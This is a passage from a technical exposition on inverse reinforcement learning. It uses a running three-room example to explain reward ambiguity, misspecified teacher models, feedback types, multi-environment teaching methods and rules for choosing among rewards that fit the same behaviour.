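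The entropy-regularised model lies between the two. In the three rooms it matches the Boltzmann-rational model, because the teacher only ever makes one choice. Elsewhere the two models can differ in which action is most common. Suppose the alternative to door A is a door into a hallway, where two more doors lead to rooms as good as A. The extra step makes the hallway door worth 8.1, compared with 9 for door A. But at a temperature of 4.5, the entropy-regularised teacher also gets a bonus for choosing between the two doors in the hallway. This raises the value of going there to 10.9, so the teacher takes the hallway door 60% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the hallway door is better, and loses 0.9 by choosing it.

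The order of the worse actions is more fragile. Suppose the teacher with a temperature of 0.5, who should almost never use door C, goes through it by accident once in a thousand walks. A learner that knows the temperature but not about the accidents infers that door C is only 0.5 × log(999) ≈ 3.5 worse than door A. It still estimates that door B is 4.5 worse, so a change in 0.1% of the teacher's behaviour makes the learner rank C above B. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that none of the three models is robust to small changes in the observed policy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) likewise concludes that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

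More data does not fix the error caused by a wrong model. The fast rates of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour still hold, but the learner converges on the reward that fits best under that model, which may be far from the true one.

### Teachers who discount differently

People's discounting is a well-studied case. The models above multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Experiments suggest that people come closer to hyperbolic discounting, which divides it by 1 + kt for some constant k. Hyperbolic discounting makes preferences change as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home gives 0. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so it seems worthwhile.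 Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

The person's behavior depends on how they handle the change. Someone who sticks to the original plan buys the membership and exercises. Someone who doesn't foresee the change buys the membership and then goes home. Someone who foresees the change never buys the membership. A learner that assumes ordinary discounting and watches the person who buys the membership and goes home would have to conclude that buying it is no worse than going straight home, when buying it lowers the reward by 1.

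Giving the learner the correct discounting rule doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate consider noisy versions of all three people, in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. Suppose the person's discount on the first step differs from γ, and actions can affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end. Then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under ordinary discounting with γ. So a robot can have an exact model of how a person discounts, fit the behaviour perfectly, and still choose wrongly if it plans with a different discount factor.

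The cause is shaping, which cancels only for the discounting it was built for. The three rooms never end, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they show the mechanism. The earlier shaped reward, with 9, 0 and −9 at the doors and 0, 0.5 and 1 per step in the rooms, gives the right door values when γ is 0.9. A learner that plans with 0.99 computes 9 for door A, 49.5 for door B and −9 + 99 = 90 for door C. It goes to C and gets no true reward, while door A would have been worth 99. Because shaping depends on the discount factor, observing a teacher under two discount factors can remove the ambiguity.

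### Comparisons, corrections and emergency stops

A teacher can also give feedback on behaviour other than their own. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian and colleagues treat four kinds of feedback as choices between trajectories:

- a demonstration ranks the teacher's trajectory above the alternatives from the same start;
- a comparison ranks any two trajectories;
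- a correction ranks an improved trajectory above the one the robot has just followed;
- an emergency stop ranks staying where the robot is above letting it continue.

If the teacher never makes mistakes, each ranking gives an inequality of the kind SCOT uses, w·(Φ⁺ − Φ⁻) ≥ 0, where Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ are the discounted feature sums of the better and worse trajectories.

In the three rooms, a teacher can say that the walk to B is better than the walk to C, which gives w_B ≥ w_C. If the robot heads for C, a correction towards B gives the same inequality. An emergency stop at the start would show only that standing still there is at least as good as going to C, which leaves B and C uncompared. Larian and colleagues prove that, in general, a stop constrains only the features that appear along the interrupted trajectory.

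Their three propositions state that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of feasible rewards than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. The set can't be larger, almost by definition, because each of the other signals is itself a comparison between two trajectories. The claim that it is strictly smaller depends on an assumption, given in the appendix, that some comparison exists which the other kind of feedback doesn't already imply. The three-room example meets this assumption for demonstrations, because no optimal walk compares B with C. It doesn't meet it for corrections, because every walk begins in the same place and a teacher can therefore make any comparison by correcting the robot. Corrections and comparisons are equally informative in that example.

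With few queries, demonstrations narrow the feasible set more than comparisons do, because a single demonstration gives many inequalities and a comparison gives only one. Larian and colleagues measured the set in a small grid with two cell colours, using between 1 and 20 randomly chosen pieces of feedback and averaging over 100 samples. Demonstrations left the smallest set at every number of queries. The sets left by comparisons were far larger at first but nearly as small by 15 to 20 queries, while those left by corrections and emergency stops levelled off at much larger sizes.

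The crossover comes much earlier in the three rooms if the teacher chooses the comparisons well. One walk through door A leaves a third of the possible rewards, and one comparison leaves half. A second walk rules out nothing more, but the two comparisons "A over B" and "B over C" together leave only a sixth. So comparisons probably started slowly in the grid partly because the pairs were chosen at random. In a set of grids with lava, randomly chosen comparisons were even less informative than emergency stops. The stops came mostly when the robot was about to enter the lava, which mattered most to the reward, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it.

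Even error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the rooms, which isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose door A is locked and a new door leads to room A 40% of the time and to room C otherwise. The new door is worth 3.6 under the true rewards, so door B, worth 4.5, is better. A learner with rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 for rooms A, B and C agrees with the teacher about every pair of rooms. But it takes the new door and loses 0.9, because it can't learn from the order alone how far B lies below A.

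A teacher's mistakes can reveal how much better one trajectory is than another, as they did for the doors. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of noisy comparisons, the odds of preferring one trajectory to another are exp(difference in return / temperature). At a temperature of 4.5, the teacher would choose the walk to A over the walk to B 73% of the time, and over the walk to C 88% of the time. The learner can recover both differences in return from these frequencies and the temperature. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work, and a learner that relies on it again has to know how a person's error rate depends on the difference in return.

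## Teaching the same reward in several environments

The learner that took the 40% door had the rooms in the right order but did not know how far B lies below A. A teacher who never makes mistakes can show this with an ordinary demonstration in the same building. The teacher goes to B instead of taking the door that leads to A 40% of the time and to C otherwise, so B must be at least as good as that gamble:

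w_B ≥ 0.4w_A + 0.6w_C

If A gives 1 and C gives 0, then B gives at least 0.4, which rules out the learner's estimate of 0.1.

More walks in the original building could not have produced this inequality. The same reward can lead to a different optimal policy in a different environment, and that policy gives its own inequalities. The true reward satisfies the inequalities from every environment, so the feasible set after several environments is the overlap of their separate feasible sets.

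### Locked doors and lotteries

Locking door A is the simplest useful change. The teacher then goes to B, which shows that w_B ≥ w_C and leaves a sixth of the possible rewards instead of a third. Locking door B or door C would reveal nothing new, because the teacher would go to A as before.

To measure B's reward as well as rank it, the learner can offer the teacher a choice between door B and a lottery door that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. On a scale where A's reward is 1, C's is 0 and B's is w_B, the lottery is worth 9p and door B is worth 9w_B. The teacher's choice shows whether w_B is above or below p, so the learner can narrow down w_B by bisection.

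With the true rewards, the teacher is indifferent at p = 0.5. Suppose it takes door B. The learner concludes that w_B is between 0.5 and 1, and tries p = 0.75. The teacher now takes the lottery, which is worth 6.75, while door B is worth 4.5, so w_B is between 0.5 and 0.75. Each choice halves the interval, and after seven choices it is 1/128 wide, which gives w_B to within 0.01. The learner still can't distinguish (1, 0.5, 0) from (10, 5, 0) or (3, 2, 1), but these differ only in scale and an added constant.

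Finding B's reward is the threshold task from machine teaching, and a teacher who picks the buildings needs only two of them. At p = 0.495 the teacher takes door B, and at p = 0.505 it takes the lottery, so B's reward lies between 0.495 and 0.505. The two choices also imply that A is at least as good as C, so the learner doesn't have to know that beforehand.

### When the learner can build anything

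The lottery comes from Amin and Singh, who consider a learner that can choose any transitions between a fixed set of states. The learner sees the agent's whole optimal policy in each environment it builds, and rewards depend only on the state.

The algorithm begins with a knockout tournament to find the state with the highest reward. The learner pairs up the states and, in each pair, lets the agent choose between staying put and moving to the other state. The agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the state with the lowest reward.

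In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and taking a lottery that leads permanently to the best state or the worst one. The learner adjusts each state's odds separately by bisection, again using one environment per round. With 100 states, each of the two tournaments takes seven rounds and the bisection takes another seven, so the learner needs about 21 environments to find all the rewards to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In general, the number of environments grows no faster than log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerance.

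A teacher who shows only optimal behaviour can bring the learner within ε of the true reward, up to scale and an additive constant, if someone can change the environment freely enough. Optimal demonstrations in a single environment could not achieve this.

Few people can set up such a lottery. An experimenter watching a mouse can move the walls of a maze but can't install a door that leads to a random place. Distance can sometimes replace the lottery, because the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose the learner can only lengthen the hallway to room A, using cells that give no reward. Each extra step multiplies the value of the route by 0.9. The teacher still goes to A with six extra steps, when the route is worth 4.78, but goes to B with seven, when it is worth 4.30. The learner can conclude that B gives between 0.48 and 0.53 times as much reward as A.

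Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for a learner that has to choose from a limited collection of environments. For each environment, the learner works out how much volume the least informative policy it might observe there would remove from the feasible set, and it picks the environment where this amount is largest. Amin and Singh prove that this rule comes close to the best possible strategy if the learner may use more environments by a logarithmic factor.

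One test of the rule used 10 by 10 grids where the learner could only place walls. One cell gave a reward of 10, five gave 1, and the rest gave nothing. Even with the best single maze found, the learner's largest error in any cell was above 5 on average, which is worse than guessing 5 for every cell. After 25 mazes chosen by the greedy rule, the error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. An error below 0.5 is small enough to distinguish the cells that give 1 from the empty ones. The random methods also seemed to have stopped improving, probably because most random mazes are alike and the learner had already learned what it could from them.

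### Tasks with a known bonus

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into a personal part, which stays the same in every task and is unknown to the learner, and a task part, which the learner knows. For a self-driving car, the personal part might cover courtesy towards pedestrians, and the task part might reward parking. The person acts to maximise the sum of the two parts.

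The known part gives the learner a unit of measurement. Suppose a task adds a bonus of b per step in room B. The teacher switches from door A to door B when 0.5 + b exceeds 1, so the bonus at which the teacher switches equals the gap between A and B. If the teacher's own rewards were ten times as large, the switch would come at 5 instead of 0.5. The learner can therefore determine the scale of the teacher's rewards, but not the constant.

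Amin and colleagues do this for all states at once. In each state the agent can either stay or move to a reference state with reward 0, and the learner adjusts each state's bonus by bisection. After O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, the learner has estimated every reward to within ε, regardless of the number of states. Economists use similar techniques to elicit preferences, but they can ask questions, while this learner only observes behaviour.

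Usually the learner doesn't choose its tasks, and the same ones may recur. If the original three rooms came up every day, the learner could copy the first demonstration forever and never find out whether B is better than C. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes instead. In each task the learner proposes a policy. If its policy loss is more than ε, the person demonstrates the optimal policy, and this counts as one mistake.

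Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every reward function still possible, and acts on the reward at its centre. A mistake shows that the demonstrated policy beats the learner's by more than ε under the true reward, although it was no better under the central reward. The learner can therefore cut the ellipsoid in half through the centre and keep the half where the demonstrated policy's advantage over the learner's is at least as large as under the central reward. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around that half.

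Each cut shrinks the volume by at least a fixed factor, but no cut can remove a reward function that is within ε/2 of the true one in every weight. The volume therefore can't shrink forever, and the learner makes at most

2d(d + 1) × log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, where d is now the number of unknown weights. With three weights and a tolerance of 0.1 per step, that is 101 mistakes, whatever tasks come up and in whatever order.

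On the worst possible sequence of tasks, any learner must make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. An adversary can choose tasks that each depend on a single weight and give the learner an even chance of being wrong. Each task then halves the uncertainty about that weight and gives no information about the others. The guaranteed upper bound on mistakes is larger than this lower bound by roughly a factor of d.

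The guarantee covers policy loss, but the learner may never identify the reward. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could cause another mistake, the reward at the centre must be within ε of the true one. But a learner that doesn't choose its tasks can't make that condition hold.

If the person shows single trajectories instead of whole policies, each demonstration should start from the state where the learner went wrong, because one that starts from the beginning might never pass through that state. The bound on mistakes then grows with 1/ε², since single trajectories are noisy and the learner has to average over batches of them.

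### Two environments can be enough

The teachers so far in this section have been strictly optimal, so each choice shows only that the chosen action is at least as good as the others. A teacher with a known temperature chooses better actions more often, and its choice probabilities reveal how much better they are. Cao and colleagues show that observing such a teacher in two environments, or even with two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant.

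For one such teacher, the learner knew everything about the reward except one number per state, the state's value. A second teacher who has the same reward but acts in another environment gives the learner a second formula for it, and the two must agree:

λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ × (expected V₁ of the next state) = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ × (expected V₂ of the next state)

With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for 2n unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward always gives another solution, so the equations can at best determine the reward up to a constant.

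The three rooms show how two discount factors separate immediate rewards from later ones. This time the doors may carry rewards as well as the rooms. Let D be how much more the learner would get for using door A than for using door C, and G how much more room A gives per step than room C. The gap in value between the two doors is then

D + G × γ/(1 − γ)

A patient teacher with γ = 0.9 chooses between the doors as if the gap were 9, so D + 9G = 9. An impatient teacher with γ = 0.5 chooses as if the gap were 1, so D + G = 1. Subtracting gives 8G = 8, so G = 1 and D = 0, and the learner can infer that the difference lies in the rooms. The shaped reward that failed when someone swapped the doors has D = 18 and G = −1. It matches the patient teacher's choices, but would make the impatient teacher choose as if the gap were 17 instead of 1.

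The second teacher must differ enough from the first. An error of 0.1 in one of the measured gaps changes G by 0.0125 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 0.11 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution.

### Checking whether the environments differ enough

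Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The rank of a system of linear equations is the number of independent equations in it. For two teachers with a known temperature, they prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. The rank depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factors, so a computer can run the test before anyone collects a demonstration.

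The three rooms and the start make four states, so the rank has to be 7. We can calculate the rank by hand for several choices of second environment. In the "rotated" building, door A leads to room B, door B to room C and door C to room A.

| Second environment | Rank | What the learner still can't determine, besides a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Same building, different discount factor | 6 | A payment common to all three doors |
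| Doors A and C swapped | 5 | That payment, and how much of door B's value comes from the door or the room |
| All three doors rotated | 6 | A payment common to all three doors |
| Doors rotated, with an exit from room A to the start | 7 | Nothing |

Swapping two other doors leaves door B leading to room B in both buildings. The learner can then raise the reward in room B and lower the reward at door B to compensate, and neither teacher's behaviour will contradict this. Rotating all the doors rules this out. The learner still cannot detect a reward that every visitor collects once, whichever door they use. That reward starts to affect behaviour when the agent can return and collect it again, so an exit back to the start in the second building reveals it.

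Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-cell grid also met the rank requirement, with the agent's moves going astray with probability 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other. Using two discount factors in a single grid was also enough. But if the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, a small error can make dependent equations look independent. For example, slightly wrong estimates for the swapped building could raise the rank above 5. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test that allows for such errors.

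No number of environments is enough to teach the full reward if the state includes something that the agent can't influence, such as the weather. Suppose the teacher gets 5 extra reward on every rainy day. This adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so the teacher's choices don't reveal it. Not learning about this bonus is usually harmless, because a learner that can't change the weather has no use for the information.

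It is therefore often enough to meet a weaker goal, which is that every reward function that fits the teachers in the observed environments gives the right policy in one particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens exactly when another rank condition holds. The condition holds exactly when watching a teacher in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further.

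One example is a grid where the wind pushes the agent one step in a random direction. The learner can't identify the true reward, because the agent doesn't control the wind. But after watching teachers under four different wind distributions, the learner had learned everything that teachers in this grid could show it. The reward it inferred differed from the true one but still produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

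A model of a firm's investment gave a similar result. The firm's productivity varies for reasons outside its control. Two environments gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification, but the learner could still predict how the firm would invest when productivity became far more volatile. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the learner could identify it exactly. Assumptions about the form of the reward can therefore replace further environments.

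### A teacher that picks environments first

In practice a teacher may have a few dozen environments to choose from, most of which reveal much the same information about the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* extends SCOT, the set-cover algorithm for choosing demonstrations, to this situation. The extended algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), assumes a teacher who knows the true reward, never makes mistakes and can use demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops.

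HSCOT first lists every distinct inequality that any available feedback could produce in any of the training environments. It then makes two rounds of greedy choices:

1. It picks the environment whose feedback could cover the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeats this until the chosen environments can cover the whole list.
2. Within those environments, it picks the individual piece of feedback that covers the most remaining inequalities, and again repeats until none are left.

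HSCOT tries first to keep the number of environments small, and second to keep the amount of feedback small. That order of priorities makes sense if setting up a new environment takes a lot of work.

In the three-room example, suppose the teacher can use the original building and the one with door A locked. The original gives the inequalities "A over B" and "A over C", and the one with door A locked gives "B over C". HSCOT picks the original first and then the other building, and one demonstration in each is enough to give all three inequalities.

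As described, HSCOT removes only duplicate inequalities from its list, while SCOT also removes those that the others imply. HSCOT can therefore use more environments than it needs. Suppose three buildings, each with a different door locked, give the inequalities "A over B", "B over C" and "A over C" respectively. The first two imply the third, but HSCOT would still use all three buildings.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 6 by 6 grids and on a navigation task with lava. For each task they generated 50 environments with the same reward weights but different layouts, and held out 10 of them to test the learner. They repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds. They compared HSCOT with a teacher that gave the same amount of feedback, drawn at random from across the environments.

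In the grids, learners taught by HSCOT had zero regret (average policy loss) in the held-out environments with all four kinds of feedback. In the lava task, their regret was close to zero. Random teaching left some regret in every case.

HSCOT also covered every inequality on its list, but this is weak evidence because the algorithm doesn't stop until it has. The regret in held-out environments is better evidence, although those environments came from the same generator as the training ones. Emergency stops were the weakest form of feedback here too. On maps of all 50 lava environments, the average regret was 0.188 after emergency stops and zero after each of the other kinds of feedback.

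The experiment doesn't quite support Larian and colleagues' conclusion that choosing environments strategically is critical, because the random teacher chose both the environments and the feedback at random. It also used slightly more environments than HSCOT did, for example 5.2 against 4.3 when teaching the grids by demonstration, so it didn't fail for lack of variety. To find out how much the choice of environments contributed, one would have to combine random environments with well-chosen feedback.

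### A learner that picks its own environments

HSCOT requires a teacher who can write down the true reward. Often the teacher can only show it through actions, so the learner must choose the environments in which a demonstration would help. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change an object's mass or friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin and colleagues study this problem for demonstrators with a known temperature.

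The method depends on measuring how much information each environment provides, which is determined by how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour responds to a small change in the reward in a given direction. If it responds strongly, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the reward in that direction. No number of demonstrations in that environment will help if the behaviour doesn't respond at all. For example, a building without a door to room C provides no information about C's reward.

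The learner adds up the information from the demonstrations it has already seen. For each available environment, it then finds the direction in which that environment has the most to add relative to this total. Villin and colleagues call the resulting ratio the information gain. They prove that

policy loss in an environment ≤ information gain × remaining uncertainty

where the remaining uncertainty is the same for every environment. The environment where the learner could do worst is therefore also the one where it has the most to learn, and the learner asks for its next demonstration there.

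How much an environment reveals depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up in which the learner goes through the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. After that, the bound on its worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many directions of the reward the environments can reveal, and the number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner kept rotating through the environments, the bound would grow with their number, since most demonstrations might come from environments that reveal nothing new.

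In their first experiment, each learner had 10 environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and saw 100 demonstrated trajectories. The researchers then measured its largest loss over 1,000 environments that it had never seen. In the "uniformly diverse" sets, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some were alike and others were isolated. The table shows the average loss over 20 runs, multiplied by 100:

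| Source of the demonstrations | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| One environment, copying the actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One environment, learning a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| All ten environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With only one environment, the learned reward transferred worse than a policy copied from the demonstrator, contrary to the usual argument for IRL that a reward transfers better than a policy.

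In the uniformly diverse sets, most of the improvement came from using several environments at all, and rotation was nearly as good as active choice. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, rotation was only slightly better than copying from a single environment, while active choice cut the loss by about a third compared with rotation. An earlier method by Buening and colleagues, which also adapts the environment to the current estimate of the reward, had a loss between the two, at 16.52. The active learner used most of its demonstrations on environments that resembled many of the others and on the most isolated one.

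The learner that skipped the warm-up did best in both kinds of set, though Villin and colleagues have a guarantee only for the version that includes it.

In another experiment, the learner had 100 mazes with randomly placed walls and three possible goals. When it chose mazes actively from the start, it needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that rotation reached with 100. With the warm-up, it caught up after about 60.

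The active learner often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls block all three goals but leave the rest of the maze open, the demonstrator has no better place to go and wanders evenly in all directions. This shows that the ordinary cells all give the same reward, so the learner can rule out explanations in which the demonstrator likes some of them for their own sake.

The inferred reward depends on how the learner models the teacher. A strictly optimal teacher with no goal in reach might stand still or walk in circles, since every policy would be equally good. A learner that assumed the teacher got a bonus for acting randomly would then wrongly conclude that the teacher liked that spot.

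### What the methods still assume

Both methods from 2026 work on small problems whose states or cells can be listed, and both assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A learner that uses many environments must also compute an optimal policy in each one, which soon takes a lot of computation. Villin and colleagues suggest learning the features with a neural network but have not tested this. Larian and colleagues leave continuous tasks to future work.

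The learner's model of the teacher also has to be right in every environment. Suppose the impatient teacher in the three rooms is twice as noisy as the learner believes. The learner then measures a gap of 0.5 instead of 1, and its equations become D + 9G = 9 and D + G = 0.5. It concludes that room A gives 1.06 more per step than room C, and that door A carries a penalty of 0.56 compared with door C. The equations still have a solution, so the learner cannot tell from them that its assumption was wrong. Villin and colleagues prove that assuming the wrong temperature adds an error to their guarantees proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal under the assumed model.

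Even with the right model, the learner can't learn more about the reward than the available environments reveal. When Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to environments outside the available set, the bound gains a second term for directions of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. Neither more demonstrations nor a better choice among the same environments reduces this term.

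## Choosing a reward when several still fit

A learner that can't get more demonstrations, comparisons or environments still has to decide how to act. Most algorithms pick one reward function that fits and treat it as the true one. Others average over all the rewards that fit, or plan for the worst case among them. The choice hardly matters in the environment where the teacher gave the demonstrations, but it can change what the learner does once someone locks door A.

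Suppose the learner in the three rooms knows that A gives 1 and that B and C each give something between 0 and 1. An optimal teacher's walks through door A add nothing about B or C. With door A locked, door B is worth 9 times B's reward and door C is worth 9 times C's. If the two rewards are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the larger one averages 2/3 and each one averages 1/2. A learner that picks either door therefore loses 9 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1.5 on average. A coin toss loses the same on average, but its worst case is half as bad:

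| Choice with door A locked | Loss under the true rewards | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door B | 0 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Door C | 4.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Fair coin | 2.25 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The worst case for door B is that B gives 0 and C gives 1. The coin's 4.5 is an average over tosses, so an unlucky toss can still lose 9.

Swapping the rewards of B and C in any reward function that fits gives another that fits equally well. The demonstrations therefore give no reason to prefer either door, and we can choose only on the basis of a prior belief about the rooms or a wish to hedge.

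### Tie-breaking rules

Maximum-margin methods pick the reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the next-best alternative by the most. In the three rooms, the gap between door A and the next-best door is largest when B and C both give 0, so the learner picks (1, 0, 0). With door A locked, B and C have the same learned reward, so the learner loses either 0 or 4.5 depending on how its program breaks ties.

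The rule assumes that the teacher's choice was as clear-cut as the bounds allow, and this assumption can cause losses even without a tie. Suppose door A is unlocked but leads to room A only 30% of the time, and to room C otherwise. The learner values door A at 2.7 and door B at 0, so it takes door A. Door B is really worth 4.5, so the learner loses 1.8.

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes the teacher earns a bonus for randomness and picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. If every walk goes through door A, lowering the rewards in B and C always makes the walks more probable, so the learner again ends up with (1, 0, 0). Without bounds on the rewards, the gap between A and the other two would grow forever. Common versions of the method therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which gives weights in the ratio (2, −1, −1) and still leaves B and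 C tied.

A third kind of rule selects simple rewards. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) apply it to tasks with a deadline, where the reward may change over time. One version finds the reward function that changes the fewest times. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending an interval for as long as one constant reward explains the teacher's choices in it, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. Another version looks for a reward built from the fewest features. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they solve a convex approximation instead.

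Cao and colleagues showed that assuming a constant reward can rule out some rewards when there is a deadline. But within each interval, the algorithm picks any constant reward that fits. For an optimal teacher in the three rooms, (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) both stay constant and need only one feature, so neither version distinguishes them.

The few-features method did well in a test that met its assumption, since the true reward had exactly two features. Shehab and colleagues used a five-by-five grid with a home cell and a water cell, whose importance to the agent drifted over 50 steps. They learned a reward in the open grid, used it to plan in a grid with barriers, and measured the log-likelihood of the optimal policy's trajectories under the resulting policy. The few-features reward scored −1.252, almost the same as the optimal policy's −1.250. A policy copied from the open grid scored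 −1.285, and maximum-entropy IRL with an unchanging reward did worse still, at −1.324.

The few-changes version also needed a lot of data. With 8 million trajectories, it found all five changes in a randomly generated reward. With 200,000, it found only 1.1 on average, because a simpler reward still fit the noisier estimates.

### Keeping a probability for every reward

Bayesian IRL can keep a probability for each reward function instead of picking one. It starts with a prior, the probability of each reward before any demonstrations, then multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward and rescales the results to get the posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says a learner can use the posterior to find policies that work well despite the remaining uncertainty, or to decide what data to collect next. Computing the posterior takes a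 lot of computation. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) explains that each sampled reward requires a round of planning to work out how a demonstrator with that reward would behave.

The posterior represents the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. No matter how many times the teacher walks through door A, the odds between (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) stay the same as in the prior. A learner whose prior gives B an average reward of 0.5 and C an average of 0.4 will choose B over C, as it would have without any demonstrations.

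To minimise its average loss, the learner only has to plan with the average reward, as the robot did when choosing between paperclips and staples. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves that this also holds when the learner moves to a new environment. In the locked-door case with a uniform prior, the average reward is (1, 0.5, 0.5), so the learner is indifferent between door B, door C and the coin, which agrees with the table.

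Lazzati and Metelli show that even a uniform prior over rewards can favour some policies over others. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single activity, and another leads to a room with a choice of two. If each activity's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the best of the three is behind the second door two-thirds of the time. So before the learner has seen the teacher do anything, it already expects the teacher to use the second door.

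Lazzati and Metelli replace the uniform prior with one that gives every deterministic policy the same weight. They present it as a mathematical device, not as a belief about the teacher, and note that the weights may become unequal in another environment. Equal weight on policies does not seem clearly more neutral than equal weight on rewards, but it makes the average reward very simple. For an optimal teacher, the rescaled average is 1 for the action the teacher took in each visited state and 0 for every other action there. In unvisited states, the algorithm gives every action a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions.

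This average reward can fail badly at the locked door. Suppose the agent can still push the door, but pushing leaves it where it is. The learner gets 1 for each push, so it values pushing forever at 10. With three actions per state, it values doors B and C at only 0.9 × 10/3 = 3, so it pushes the locked door forever and loses 4.5. If the learner removes the locked door from its options, B and C tie again.

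Lazzati and Metelli found the same tendency in simulations. When they moved the learner to a grid where the arrow actions worked in reverse, its policy mostly replayed the teacher's actions. For an entropy-regularised teacher who reaches every state, the average reward is the logarithm of the teacher's policy. In the three-room example, this is the earlier reward that only restates the teacher's behaviour.

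### Preparing for the worst case

A learner without a prior it trusts can minimise its largest possible loss instead. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) set out this approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They released a first version in January 2025 as *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and the work later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They describe a use of the reward by the set of outputs x that the learner can choose from and a loss, Loss(r, x), which it suffers if r is the true reward. The learner then solves

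minimise over x: the largest value of Loss(r, x) over all r in the feasible set

The output x can be a policy, a number or a reward function, depending on the use. Skalse and colleagues ask whether a use tolerates the ambiguity. This problem also measures how much loss the ambiguity can cause. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use.

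A walk through door A has an uninformativeness of 0 in the original building and 4.5 when door A is locked, where the solution is the fair coin. If the teacher adds that B is better than C, the uninformativeness is also 0 with door A locked. If the building also has the door that leads to A 40% of the time and to C otherwise, the learner should take door B with probability 0.6 and the new door with probability 0.4, and its worst-case loss is 2.16.

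The best output may be a reward that doesn't fit the feedback. Suppose the feedback shows that one of B and C gives 1 and the other gives 0, but not which, so only (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) fit. If the learner picks the wrong one, its output is 1.41 from the true reward. If it outputs (1, 0.5, 0.5), which cannot be the true reward, the distance is 0.71 in either case.

Guarding against the worst case still requires assumptions, because the answer depends on which rewards the learner considers possible. If B could give as little as −1 while C still gives between 0 and 1, the learner should take door B only a third of the time. This holds even if a negative reward in B is extremely unlikely, because the method doesn't take probabilities into account.

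Finding the policy with the smallest worst-case loss is also hard to compute in general. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves an easier problem, which is to estimate how much higher the return of one given policy is than that of another. It accepts demonstrations from teachers with a known limit on their losses, as well as comparisons of trajectories or policies. It works as follows:

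1. Estimate from data how often each policy visits each state and action, and how the demonstrators' environments behave.
2. Find the largest difference in return, M, and the smallest, m, that any feasible reward gives.
3. Report the midpoint, (M + m)/2, with a worst-case error of (M − m)/2.

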